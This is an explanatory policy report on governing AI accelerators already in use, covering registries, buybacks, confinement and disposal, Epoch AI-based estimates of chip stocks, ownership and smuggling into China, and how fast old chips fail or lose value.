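# Registering, Buying Back and Retiring AI Chips Already in Use

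## Why do AI chips already in use need rules of their own?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example, and Google makes its own, called TPUs. Governments have begun to regulate AI chips because anyone who wants to build a powerful AI model needs thousands of them. Most rules and proposals so far cover the sale or export of chips, or features that manufacturers would build into future ones. But owners around the world already run millions of AI chips, and a smaller set of proposals deals with these: registering them, paying owners to give them up, confining them to licensed or inspected data centers, and controlling their disposal.

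### Accelerators and clusters

Training a model consists mainly of repeatedly multiplying and adding large grids of numbers. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an accelerator does thousands at once. Nvidia's accelerators grew out of graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images, and the industry still calls them GPUs.

One accelerator can run a small model, but training a large one takes a cluster. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines a cluster as any amount of computing power that can be viewed as a single system. Operators typically put about eight accelerators in a server and connect the servers with a very fast network. During training, each accelerator handles a share of the data or of the model and swaps results with the others at every step.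 Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so most clusters are housed within a single large data center. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies with the most capable models were already using clusters of more than 100,000 H100s.

Chips differ a lot in power, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. For a mixed stock, they multiply the number of chips of each type by that type's speed relative to an H100, then add the results. Nvidia's older A100 has a bit under a third of the H100's rated speed, so a university with 300 A100s holds roughly 95 H100-equivalents. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and link speed, and 95 H100-equivalents of old cards scattered over a campus are much less useful for a big training run than 95 H100s in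 one room.

### Why governments look to chips

Anyone who holds a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it and send it abroad for almost nothing. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why that makes them a good point of control. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it needs thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a government can keep them from a particular buyer. Computing power is easy to measure. The supply chain is also very concentrated, with Nvidia designing most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan making them, and the Dutch company ASML supplying essential machines. Rules for these chips would also affect only a tiny share of the chips produced, since high-end AI chips for data centers made up less than 0.00025% of the total as of 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

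AI chips become harder to regulate in some ways after they are sold. Production is concentrated, but a government that wants to regulate chips already in use has to deal with thousands of owners. Outsiders can detect a data center that draws as much power as a town, but they can hardly detect a single server in an office. An official can still work out how much computing power a chip adds, provided they know the chip exists.

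Governments and researchers propose such controls for three main reasons. One is export control. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced accelerators to China. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that these restrictions depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and notice when a buyer in a third country passes it on, but provide no means of doing either.

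Another goal is to oversee large training runs. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari notes that both relied on the developers' own figures. Regulators could check those figures against a record of chips. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed, a plausible rate for a large run, does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. A developer who owns or rents far fewer chips than that could not have finished the run in that time.

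The most ambitious goal is an international limit on AI development. Ansari surveys several proposals, including a chip agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that relies partly on chip registries. Old chips matter most for this goal because a state that had accounted only for its new chips could run a forbidden project on its old ones.

### What a built-in control does, and which chips lack it

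A built-in control is a feature of a chip or its firmware that lets someone verify or limit the chip's location or use. Firmware is low-level software, stored on the device, that starts and manages the chip. Researchers call these features "hardware-enabled mechanisms". Several are still at the design stage, but one, location verification, is close to ordinary use.

Location verification usually works by having a server at a known place send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,500 kilometres. In practice the limit is closer to 1,000 kilometres, because light moves more slowly in optical fibre. An owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. Timings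 from several servers narrow the area.

The server also has to verify that the answer comes from the right chip, or a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Singapore to reply in its place. It can do this through attestation, in which the chip signs a report about itself with a secret key that the manufacturer put inside it. A remote service then checks the signature and compares the report with what an untampered chip would send.

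Nvidia now offers a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. The owner installs it on the computers that house the chips, and it reports to a service that Nvidia runs. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported in December 2025 that the feature would come first to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time, and that the company was still examining options for the two generations before it, Hopper and Ampere. Nvidia has since listed Hopper, the generation of the H100, among the chips the tool supports, so the tool can take an inventory of H100s. But it provides attestation, the cryptographic proof that would make such an inventory hard to fake, only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin. Nvidia does not list Ampere, the generation of the A100, as supported.

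Even where the feature exists, an owner can usually decline it. Nvidia first described the tool as "opt-in" and customer-installed, and added that its GPUs contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. But on November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require non-US neoclouds (smaller cloud firms that rent out accelerators) to use the tool. It said the tool covered over 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions in use. Nvidia presumably has the most leverage over customers who hope to buy more chips from it, and little over someone who bought a server from a reseller three years ago. It is harder to say how far engineers could retrofit stronger controls to chips already sold.

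The Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling that would require a security mechanism on advanced chips, has a similar gap. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee version of March 2026, which applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, starting up to a year after enactment. An older chip could therefore come under the requirement when it next changes hands abroad, but not if it stays where it is or changes hands inside the United States.

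The tracking mechanism need not be electronic. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company statements as alternatives to location signals. An inspector can count an older chip such as the A100 as easily as a new one. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. In mid-November 2026, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defense act.

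More ambitious controls are years away. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop an on-chip meter that counts the operations a chip performs, and that the meter would take another four years to spread widely. For much of those five and a half to eight years, manufacturers would go on selling chips without it. An ungoverned chip is a working accelerator that has no built-in control and is not subject to mandatory registration or inspection. The number of ungoverned chips is still growing, although some analysts expect the older ones to stop mattering as they age.

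### Who holds them

The biggest holders of AI chips are large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power and use a good deal of it themselves. Cloud providers already log their hardware, the types of accelerator they allocate and the hours each customer uses, because they need those records for billing. Neoclouds such as Lambda and IREN, both of which tried Fleet Intelligence before its general release, keep similar records on a smaller scale.

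Chips owned by universities, and by companies with a few servers of their own, are harder to track because they don't appear in any cloud provider's records. Many researchers would leave these owners alone. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, and O'Gara and colleagues think it is easier and better to focus on the few largest developers than on startups and academics. That seems right for overseeing training runs, because a few dozen chips can't train a frontier model. It works less well for an international limit, because a determined buyer could collect chips from many small owners. A thousand owners with 32 H100s each together hold as many chips as the three-month training run above would need.

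Resellers include distributors, server assemblers and used-equipment dealers. They may hold a chip for only a few weeks, but the record of who has it can be lost at each sale. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia's new requirement affects its resellers abroad, especially those with business in Malaysia and Singapore.

Holders of smuggled chips have good reason to stay out of any record. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes vendors at a market in Shenzhen openly selling H100s that US rules forbid them to have, and disputes a past statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China, according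 to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026). The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* put it at up to 1.5 million GPUs.

### Four policies for chips already sold

- Under registration, owners enter their chips in a registry, an official record of who holds which chips and where, which they update at each transfer; for chips already sold it would have to start with a one-time count, or census. It serves all three goals, since export officials, regulators of training runs and treaty inspectors all need to know where the chips are.
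- In a buyback a government or company pays an owner who surrenders a chip, and in a trade-in the owner gets a discount or credit toward a chip with built-in controls. Either would shrink the ungoverned stock, which mainly helps an international limit, and would also leave fewer old chips for smugglers to buy.
- Confinement is a rule that chips may run only in licensed or inspected data centers, while their owners use them remotely. It mainly serves oversight of large training runs and an international limit, because inspectors would have a known list of buildings to visit.
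- Controlled disposal sets conditions on decommissioning, the point at which an owner takes a chip out of service by reselling, storing, recycling or destroying it. For export control it would close off a source of untraceable used chips, and under an international limit it would show that chips a state had written off were really gone.

These four measures are mostly proposals. Sastry and colleagues include an international chip registry among their policy options, but say they disagree among themselves about which options would be desirable. No government has yet run any of the measures as a programme for AI chips, so much of the evidence on whether owners would comply comes from other kinds of goods.

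A recent US rule applies to data centers abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) released it on November 15, effective four days later, to stop companies from getting around the export restrictions by using chips remotely in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule restricts whom a data center may serve but not where the chips are kept, so an owner with no customers headquartered in those countries can keep them in any building.

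## How many AI chips are in use, and how many can be traced to an owner?

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI accelerators with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, and seven US companies owned roughly 78% of that capacity. These figures are estimates, because chipmakers seldom publish unit sales and outsiders have to reconstruct them from company accounts. The most detailed public reconstruction is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that also tracks chip owners and large data centers.

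### From revenue to chips

Nvidia reports its quarterly revenue from data center computing hardware, but not how many chips it ships. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data estimates the number by splitting the revenue among chip models, mostly based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors, and dividing each part by an estimated price. Revenue from the Hopper generation (the H100 and the similar H200) comes to about $126 billion, or 4.2 million chips at an average price of about $30,000. The full model, in which prices vary by year, gives 4.3 million through October 2025.

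Nvidia's Jensen Huang disclosed a number to check this against: 4 million Hoppers sold outside China. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the group partly tuned its model to fit. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a bug had pushed the Hopper count above Huang's number, and the group then raised its assumed prices. Blackwell is a fairer test. The model has 2.54 million and Huang's figure works out at 3 million, so the model was about 15% too low. (Huang's slide showed 6 million, because it counted the two pieces of silicon in each Blackwell separately.)

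Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which helps design them and publishes its revenue from AI chips. Broadcom took in $8–8.5 billion from custom accelerators in 2024. About $1 billion of that came from Meta, the other main customer, which leaves $7–7.5 billion from Google. TPUs have no public price, so to convert this revenue into a number of chips, Epoch AI estimates the price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $1,000/(1 − 0.6) = $2,500. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts, whose estimates vary widely. It settled on about 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025. The US Commerce Department said 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China.

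All these estimates have to fit within what factories could produce. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components uses chip counts to estimate how many silicon wafers and how much advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory the chips required, then compares those amounts with estimated supply. It allows for the months between manufacture and shipment, and for chips that Nvidia and AMD have made but not yet sold. If the chips would have needed more packaging than TSMC could provide, the count must be too high. The check is less able to detect undercounts because the supply estimates are rough.

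Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. The group's corrections suggest that it needs margins that wide. In March 2026, it cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed the real number. Two months earlier, it had changed its assumptions about which TPU models Google was buying, which raised its estimate of the computing power of all TPUs by 36% but the number of TPUs by only 5%.

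Chip counts and H100-equivalents can differ a lot, so it matters which one a source uses. A Trainium2's rated speed is about two-thirds of an H100's, and that of Huawei's older 910B is about a third, while the newest chips' rated speed is several times the H100's. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which Epoch AI's *AI chips* converts to 2 million H100-equivalents.

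In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. With revisions and newer sales data, the estimate for the end of 2025 is about 20 million. Some of those chips were still in boxes or half-built data centers. Assuming a three-month lag between sale and operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running. The number of physical chips is less certain. Hoppers, Blackwells, Trainium2s and Ascends alone add up to about 9.5 million, and TPUs, AMD's chips, A100s and the models Nvidia made for China bring the total to well over ten million. The count leaves out smaller chip designers, which probably account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

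The stock has grown a great deal since then. If 2026 sales are 2.5 times those of 2025, in line with the growth that Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, the total will pass 45 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. The ownership figures below are for the end of 2025.

### From chips to owners

Most of the world's AI computing power runs on Nvidia chips, so the hard part is working out who bought them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue. These are the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data center fleets: Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Financial analysts have estimated each company's share of that revenue, and Epoch AI checks the estimates against the company's capital spending. Analysts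 put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised this to about 13% for 2025, because an unchanged share would mean Nvidia chips had become a smaller part of Meta's spending during an AI building boom, which seems wrong. It puts Microsoft at 21%, Amazon and Google at about 9% each, and Oracle at 7–8%.

Big buyers pay less per chip, so their share of chips is slightly larger than their share of revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, they get (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips per dollar as the market as a whole. With half the market and a discount of 5–10%, they get 3–6% more chips than their revenue share implies.

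Many of these chips reach their owners through server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's percentages include these indirect sales, because the hyperscalers' direct purchases alone are unlikely to reach half of revenue. Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to the server maker, so the ownership data can count chips weeks or months before their owners receive them.

The group used other methods to estimate smaller owners' chips. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported that it added 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. For 2025 it published only megawatts, so the group divided those by the power each chip model needs, which gave about 520,000 GPUs (90% interval 507,000–534,000), or 852,000 H100-equivalents. For xAI, now part of SpaceX, the group used the capacity of the company's two big data centers in the Memphis area,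 about 550,000 H100-equivalents.

Ownership is very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those came from its own TPUs (interval 3.1–4.5 million). Chinese companies had just over 5% of the total through official channels. Epoch AI's newer dataset of customs records and domestic production puts China's share at about 10% of the computing power sold since 2022, and the US share at 72%. Smuggling would explain much of the gap between the two Chinese figures.

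*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, reports that of 20.2 million chips, 15.7 million belong to a known company, 1.12 million belong to Chinese owners and 3.36 million belong to others. The study calls the units "chips", but the figures only add up as H100-equivalents. The hyperscalers' 71% of 20.2 million is 14.3 million, and xAI and CoreWeave bring it to 15.7 million.

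The 15.7 million counted as traced come from revenue shares, power figures and company statements, and nobody has followed individual chips to their owners. Even for the traced capacity, the public mostly doesn't know which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the group's work on data centers had identified the facilities for only 15% of the world total. The group searched only for large sites, so a wider search would find more. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) used company announcements, rankings of supercomputers and other public sources, and estimated that its data covered 10–20% of world capacity. Google presumably knows where its TPUs are, so locating the largest owners' chips is mostly a matter of asking them.

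### How many chips smugglers have moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough estimate of smuggling, puts the computing power smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI made two separate estimates and combined them.

One estimate starts from chips that left the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations describe about a dozen cases, which add up to some 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. One is the $2.5 billion server case involving Supermicro employees. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China and implies that most of the rest did too. The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's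 sites. Nobody has proved that the missing 50,000 went to China, and the estimate's range for this case starts at zero.

To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all smuggling has been detected, with a range of 10–80%. It bases that rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. The rate is close to a guess, and the resulting diversion estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents depends heavily on it.

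The other estimate starts from the black market inside China, where reporters have found dozens of sellers. The group multiplies the number of sellers (38–150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (from about 200 to 12,000), then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. That gives about 700,000 chips. The two estimates are reassuringly close, but they are not fully independent, since five of the known cases appear in both. The interval for the combined estimate is probably somewhat too narrow.

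The estimate builds mainly on *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from CNAS, a Washington think tank. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS figures to 2025.

| Estimate | Years | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.01 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
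| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.09 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

The table's columns for physical chips and H100-equivalents are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites "over 450,000" smuggled chips. These are physical chips, and the figure appears to be the table's 466,000 rather than ChinaTalk's 452,000 H100-equivalents. The press figure of up to 1.5 million smuggled GPUs is near the top of the range if it counts H100-equivalents, but well outside the range if it counts physical chips.

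Trade statistics can be used to estimate smuggling without depending on anyone getting caught. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference, around $3 billion, would buy about 100,000 chips at roughly the price per chip in the Supermicro case. This estimate covers only one route, and only shipments that Chinese customs recorded as servers from Malaysia, so a total of several hundred thousand smuggled chips seems plausible.

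### The balance

A government that wanted to know how much computing power is unaccounted for could do a simple subtraction: chips produced, minus chips traced to an owner, minus chips retired. In H100-equivalents, for the end of 2025, it looks like this:

| | Central estimate (millions) | Rough range (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produced and sold | 20.2 | 17.2–23.2 |
| Traced to seven companies | 15.7 | 13.1–18.3 |
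| Retired by everyone else | 0.1 | 0–0.3 |
| **Unexplained** | **4.4** | **3.2–5.6** |

The ranges are judgments based on how wrong past estimates have been. The total has a margin of 15%, which matches the error in the Blackwell estimate. The traced share, 78%, has a margin of five percentage points. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the ownership data records an error of about that size. Until April 2026, the data also counted Oracle's chips under "Other", which inflated that category by about 1 million H100-equivalents.

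Retirement has little effect on these figures yet. Epoch AI doesn't model it, so the traced figure includes some dead chips, and only those held by untraced owners need to be subtracted. Nvidia's computing revenue in the year to January 2023 was $11.3 billion, enough for about 900,000 A100s, or 300,000 H100-equivalents. Even if all those chips had been retired, untraced owners probably held only a fraction of them.

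Most of the traced figure is a share of estimated sales, so if the total is too high, the traced part is probably too high as well. Treating the total and the traced part as independent, each with a 15% margin, would give an error of 3.8 million, almost as large as the unexplained amount. A better approach is to write the unexplained amount as *P*(1 − *s*) − *R*, where *P* is the total, *s* the traced share and *R* the retirements. The margin on *P* then contributes about 0.7 million, the margin on *s* about 1.0 million and retirements very little. Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives a combined margin of about 1.2 million.

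Of the 4.4 million, about 1.1 million are chips that Chinese companies bought officially, 0.7 million from Huawei and 0.4 million from Nvidia, so their country is known. Subtracting these and another 0.66 million smuggled chips leaves about 2.6 million, with a range of roughly 1 to 4 million. Most of these probably belong to neoclouds, many of them in projects that foreign governments support. The rest belong to research laboratories and companies that run their own servers. Tesla, for instance, reported 120,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025.

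An uncertainty of 1.2 million is almost twice the central estimate for all smuggled chips, so subtracting one public figure from another can't reveal smuggling, let alone a single hidden cluster. Even the low end of the unexplained amount, 3.2 million, is enough for 100 clusters of 32,000 H100s, each of which could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three months. Most of those chips are surely doing ordinary work for ordinary customers, but nobody can show that from published figures.

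### What compelled records would add, and where they run out

Much of this uncertainty exists only because companies keep their sales figures private. For example, one sentence from Amazon corrected an error of 1.1 million Trainium2 chips. A government that could compel Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom to report shipments by model would no longer need to estimate them by dividing revenue by price, and the error in the total would mostly disappear. The number of Huawei chips would remain uncertain for every government except China's.

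Chipmakers' records are less complete on who owns the chips. When Nvidia sells to a server maker, the server maker's invoices are better evidence of who bought the finished machine, and if the sale went through a distributor, the distributor's invoices are better still. Together, these invoices should identify the first owner of most of the 2.6 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" category, since a neocloud has little reason to hide its purchases. Matching serial numbers across the invoices would also replace estimated shares with a list of actual chips.

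Customs records can reveal diverted chips, but only if someone compares the exporting country's records with the importing country's. The Malaysian gap appears when China's import figures are compared with Malaysia's export figures, and the US government can't compel either country to release the underlying declarations. Private investigators have still made considerable progress with the available records. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, combined Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers to trace routes into China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. CNAS argues that detailed data on smuggling is hard to collect under existing US law. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for rules requiring sellers to identify their customers, because the US government otherwise can't know how China uses the computing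 power it gets.

Sales records identify a chip's buyer, but the chip may change hands several times afterward. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI assumes that it retired about half of them the following year. Those retired GPUs may still be running under another owner, but an invoice from 2022 would still list CoreWeave as the owner.

Leasing separates the owner from the user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. Ownership can also be unclear. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on the ownership data notes that outside investors own part of some xAI data centers, and that a company may pledge a cluster as collateral for a loan. A record of owners would need separate entries for the legal owner, the operator and perhaps the lender.

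Using chips as collateral also means that a bankruptcy could make them harder to trace. If a neocloud fails, its lenders or a liquidator may sell thousands of accelerators in lots to whoever bids, and the neocloud's staff and records may disappear with it. The number of chips already sold this way is unknown, but many neoclouds are young companies, and a downturn could put a lot of used hardware on the market at once.

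Some chips spend long periods in storage between delivery and use. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in late 2026, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. Their combined computing power is nearly equal to the central estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. A sales record would list them as delivered, although no data center is running them.

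When chips are smuggled, the records may be false. In the Supermicro case, the buyer on paper could not use or even store the servers it ordered, according to prosecutors. An invoice naming that buyer would still have looked complete. Megaspeed's missing chips were discovered only because Nvidia had a count from the company's sites to compare with the import records.

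## Will the problem solve itself as old chips age?

AI chips break down and lose value, and better ones come out every year or two. A government could therefore put controls only on new chips and wait for the problem to shrink. That would work for some purposes, because the chips in use today will soon provide only a small part of the world's computing power. But most of them will keep working for years, and developers keep finding ways to train better AI models on the same hardware.

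### How often chips fail

Some of the best public figures on failures come from large training runs, where operators log faults carefully because one bad chip can halt thousands of others. Meta recorded 268 GPU-related failures in 54 days while training Llama 3.1 on 16,384 H100s. Epoch AI calculates that this is one failure per GPU about every nine years, or about 11% of the GPUs a year. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* gives 9%, apparently for the same run, so it may count fewer types of fault. The older GPUs in the Titan supercomputer failed once every 2.9 years on average, or nearly 30% a year.

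These rates overstate how fast chips die, because operators can clear many faults with a restart or a repair. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs in which hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, yet 95–97% of the time still went to useful training. Faulty GPU computation had been the leading cause of interruptions, but it fell to fourth after engineers fixed specific faults and quickly isolated bad GPUs. Failure rates therefore depend partly on the operator's skill. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) used two and a half years of error data from A100s, H100s and a third Nvidia model, and projected that larger systems would need 5–20% spare capacity to cope with failures. That much spare capacity is expensive for a cloud company, but an owner with some spare servers could keep an old cluster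 running.

The evidence on how long chips last in service is mostly anecdotal. Goedecke, a software blogger, has collected several examples. Google says it runs eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. An anonymous commenter reported that a university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which would be under 4% a year. But Shilov reported in Tom's Hardware that an unnamed Google architect expected data center GPUs to last only one to three years. People often repeat that claim, but little evidence supports it. Epoch AI assumes a typical lifespan of three to six years.

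### How long they stay profitable

Owners may also switch off chips that still work. Since late 2025, investors have argued about how soon that happens, because it affects the profits of the big technology companies. A company spreads the cost of a server over its expected useful life, so a longer life means a lower cost each year. Amazon raised its estimate of server life from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), and the current dispute is about lives of five or six years. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

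Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, argues in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* that AI chips have short useful lives. The price of renting an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 an hour to $2.10 by mid-December 2025, and an A100 rented for $1.35. He argues that these prices barely cover operating costs, and that an old chip may eventually cost more in electricity and cooling than it earns. At $2.10 an hour, the H100 was nowhere near that point. It draws 700 watts, and a data center uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the electricity costs about 14 cents an hour. Staff, buildings and networks add to the operating cost.

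Kshirsagar's argument about scarce power is better. A data center with a fixed power supply can earn more by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt. The computing power of leading AI supercomputers has grown about 2.5 times a year and their power needs about 2.0 times, according to Pilz and colleagues, so performance per watt improves by about a quarter each year. At that rate, a four-year-old machine does only about 40% as much work per watt as a new one. Its owner has a good reason to unplug it, but also to sell it to someone with power to spare. Kshirsagar doubts that there are enough such buyers to support prices, though he accepts that old chips will sell at some price.

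Resale prices fall quickly. Epoch AI assumes a drop of 30% a year, which roughly matches anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for half their original price two years after release. It also fits the improvement in new chips, whose performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. A used chip would have to lose about a third of its price each year to remain as good a deal. The analyst Gil Luria gave Gulf News a steeper figure, saying that chips lose 85–90% of their value within three to four years, compared with 66–76% at a 30% annual drop. Even at the slower rate, a chip is worth 34% of its original price after three years, while a company that depreciates it over six years still values it at 50%. The critics therefore have a point about the accounts, but a chip that still sells for a third of its original price is useful to somebody.

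Ma summarizes three reasons the research firm Alpine Macro gave for expecting chips to have longer useful lives. Better software has made the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Running a finished model, known as inference, often doesn't require the newest hardware. And China wants more chips than it can get, including through the black market. Chinese demand should worry export officials, even though it reassures investors. A state with a secret AI project would also care much less about profit, and could run old chips at a loss.

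### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Epoch AI estimates that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, today's stock would make up about 9% of the total after two years and 3% after three. But the average includes an unusual surge in 2023. Epoch AI reports that capacity tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* put growth over a year at 2.6-fold in November 2026. Chip sales are growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown. If capacity growth settles at 2.5-fold a year, today's stock would still make up 16% of the total after two years and 6% after three.

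A generation of chips can lose most of its share of total computing power even if its own computing power doesn't fall. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere chips, mainly A100s, provided 87% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI chips in late 2022 and 21% two years later. Over the same period, their combined computing power rose by about a tenth, even after allowing for failures.

### Share or absolute number

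Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, reject the case for waiting. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. Their draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They argue that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because a hidden cluster can train a dangerous model just as well even if the rest of the world has ten times as many chips. Barnett (2026) repeats the argument in *The Closing Window*, but he coauthored the treaty proposal, so this isn't independent support.

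Better training methods make the argument stronger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. After two years, a fixed stock of chips could therefore train what would have taken nine times as much hardware at the start. If a fraction *f* of the chips fails each year, world capacity grows by a factor *g* and training efficiency by a factor *a*, then after *t* years:

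- the old stock's share of world capacity is ((1 − *f*)/*g*)ᵗ
- its training ability, compared with the start, is (*a*(1 − *f*))ᵗ

The table shows the results after two years. If every failure is treated as fatal, the 9% failure rate is close to that of Meta's H100s, and the 30% rate is close to Titan's.

| Assumption | No failures | 9% fail a year | 30% fail a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Share of world capacity** | | | |
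| Capacity grows 3.3× a year | 9% | 8% | 4% |
| Capacity grows 2.5× a year | 16% | 13% | 8% |
| Capacity grows 1.5× a year | 44% | 37% | 22% |
| **Training ability compared with the start** | | | |
| Efficiency improves 10× a year | 100× | 83× | 49× |
| Efficiency improves 3× a year | 9× | 7.5× | 4.4× |
| Efficiency improves 1.5× a year | 2.3× | 1.9× | 1.1× |
| Efficiency doesn't improve | 1× | 0.8× | 0.5× |

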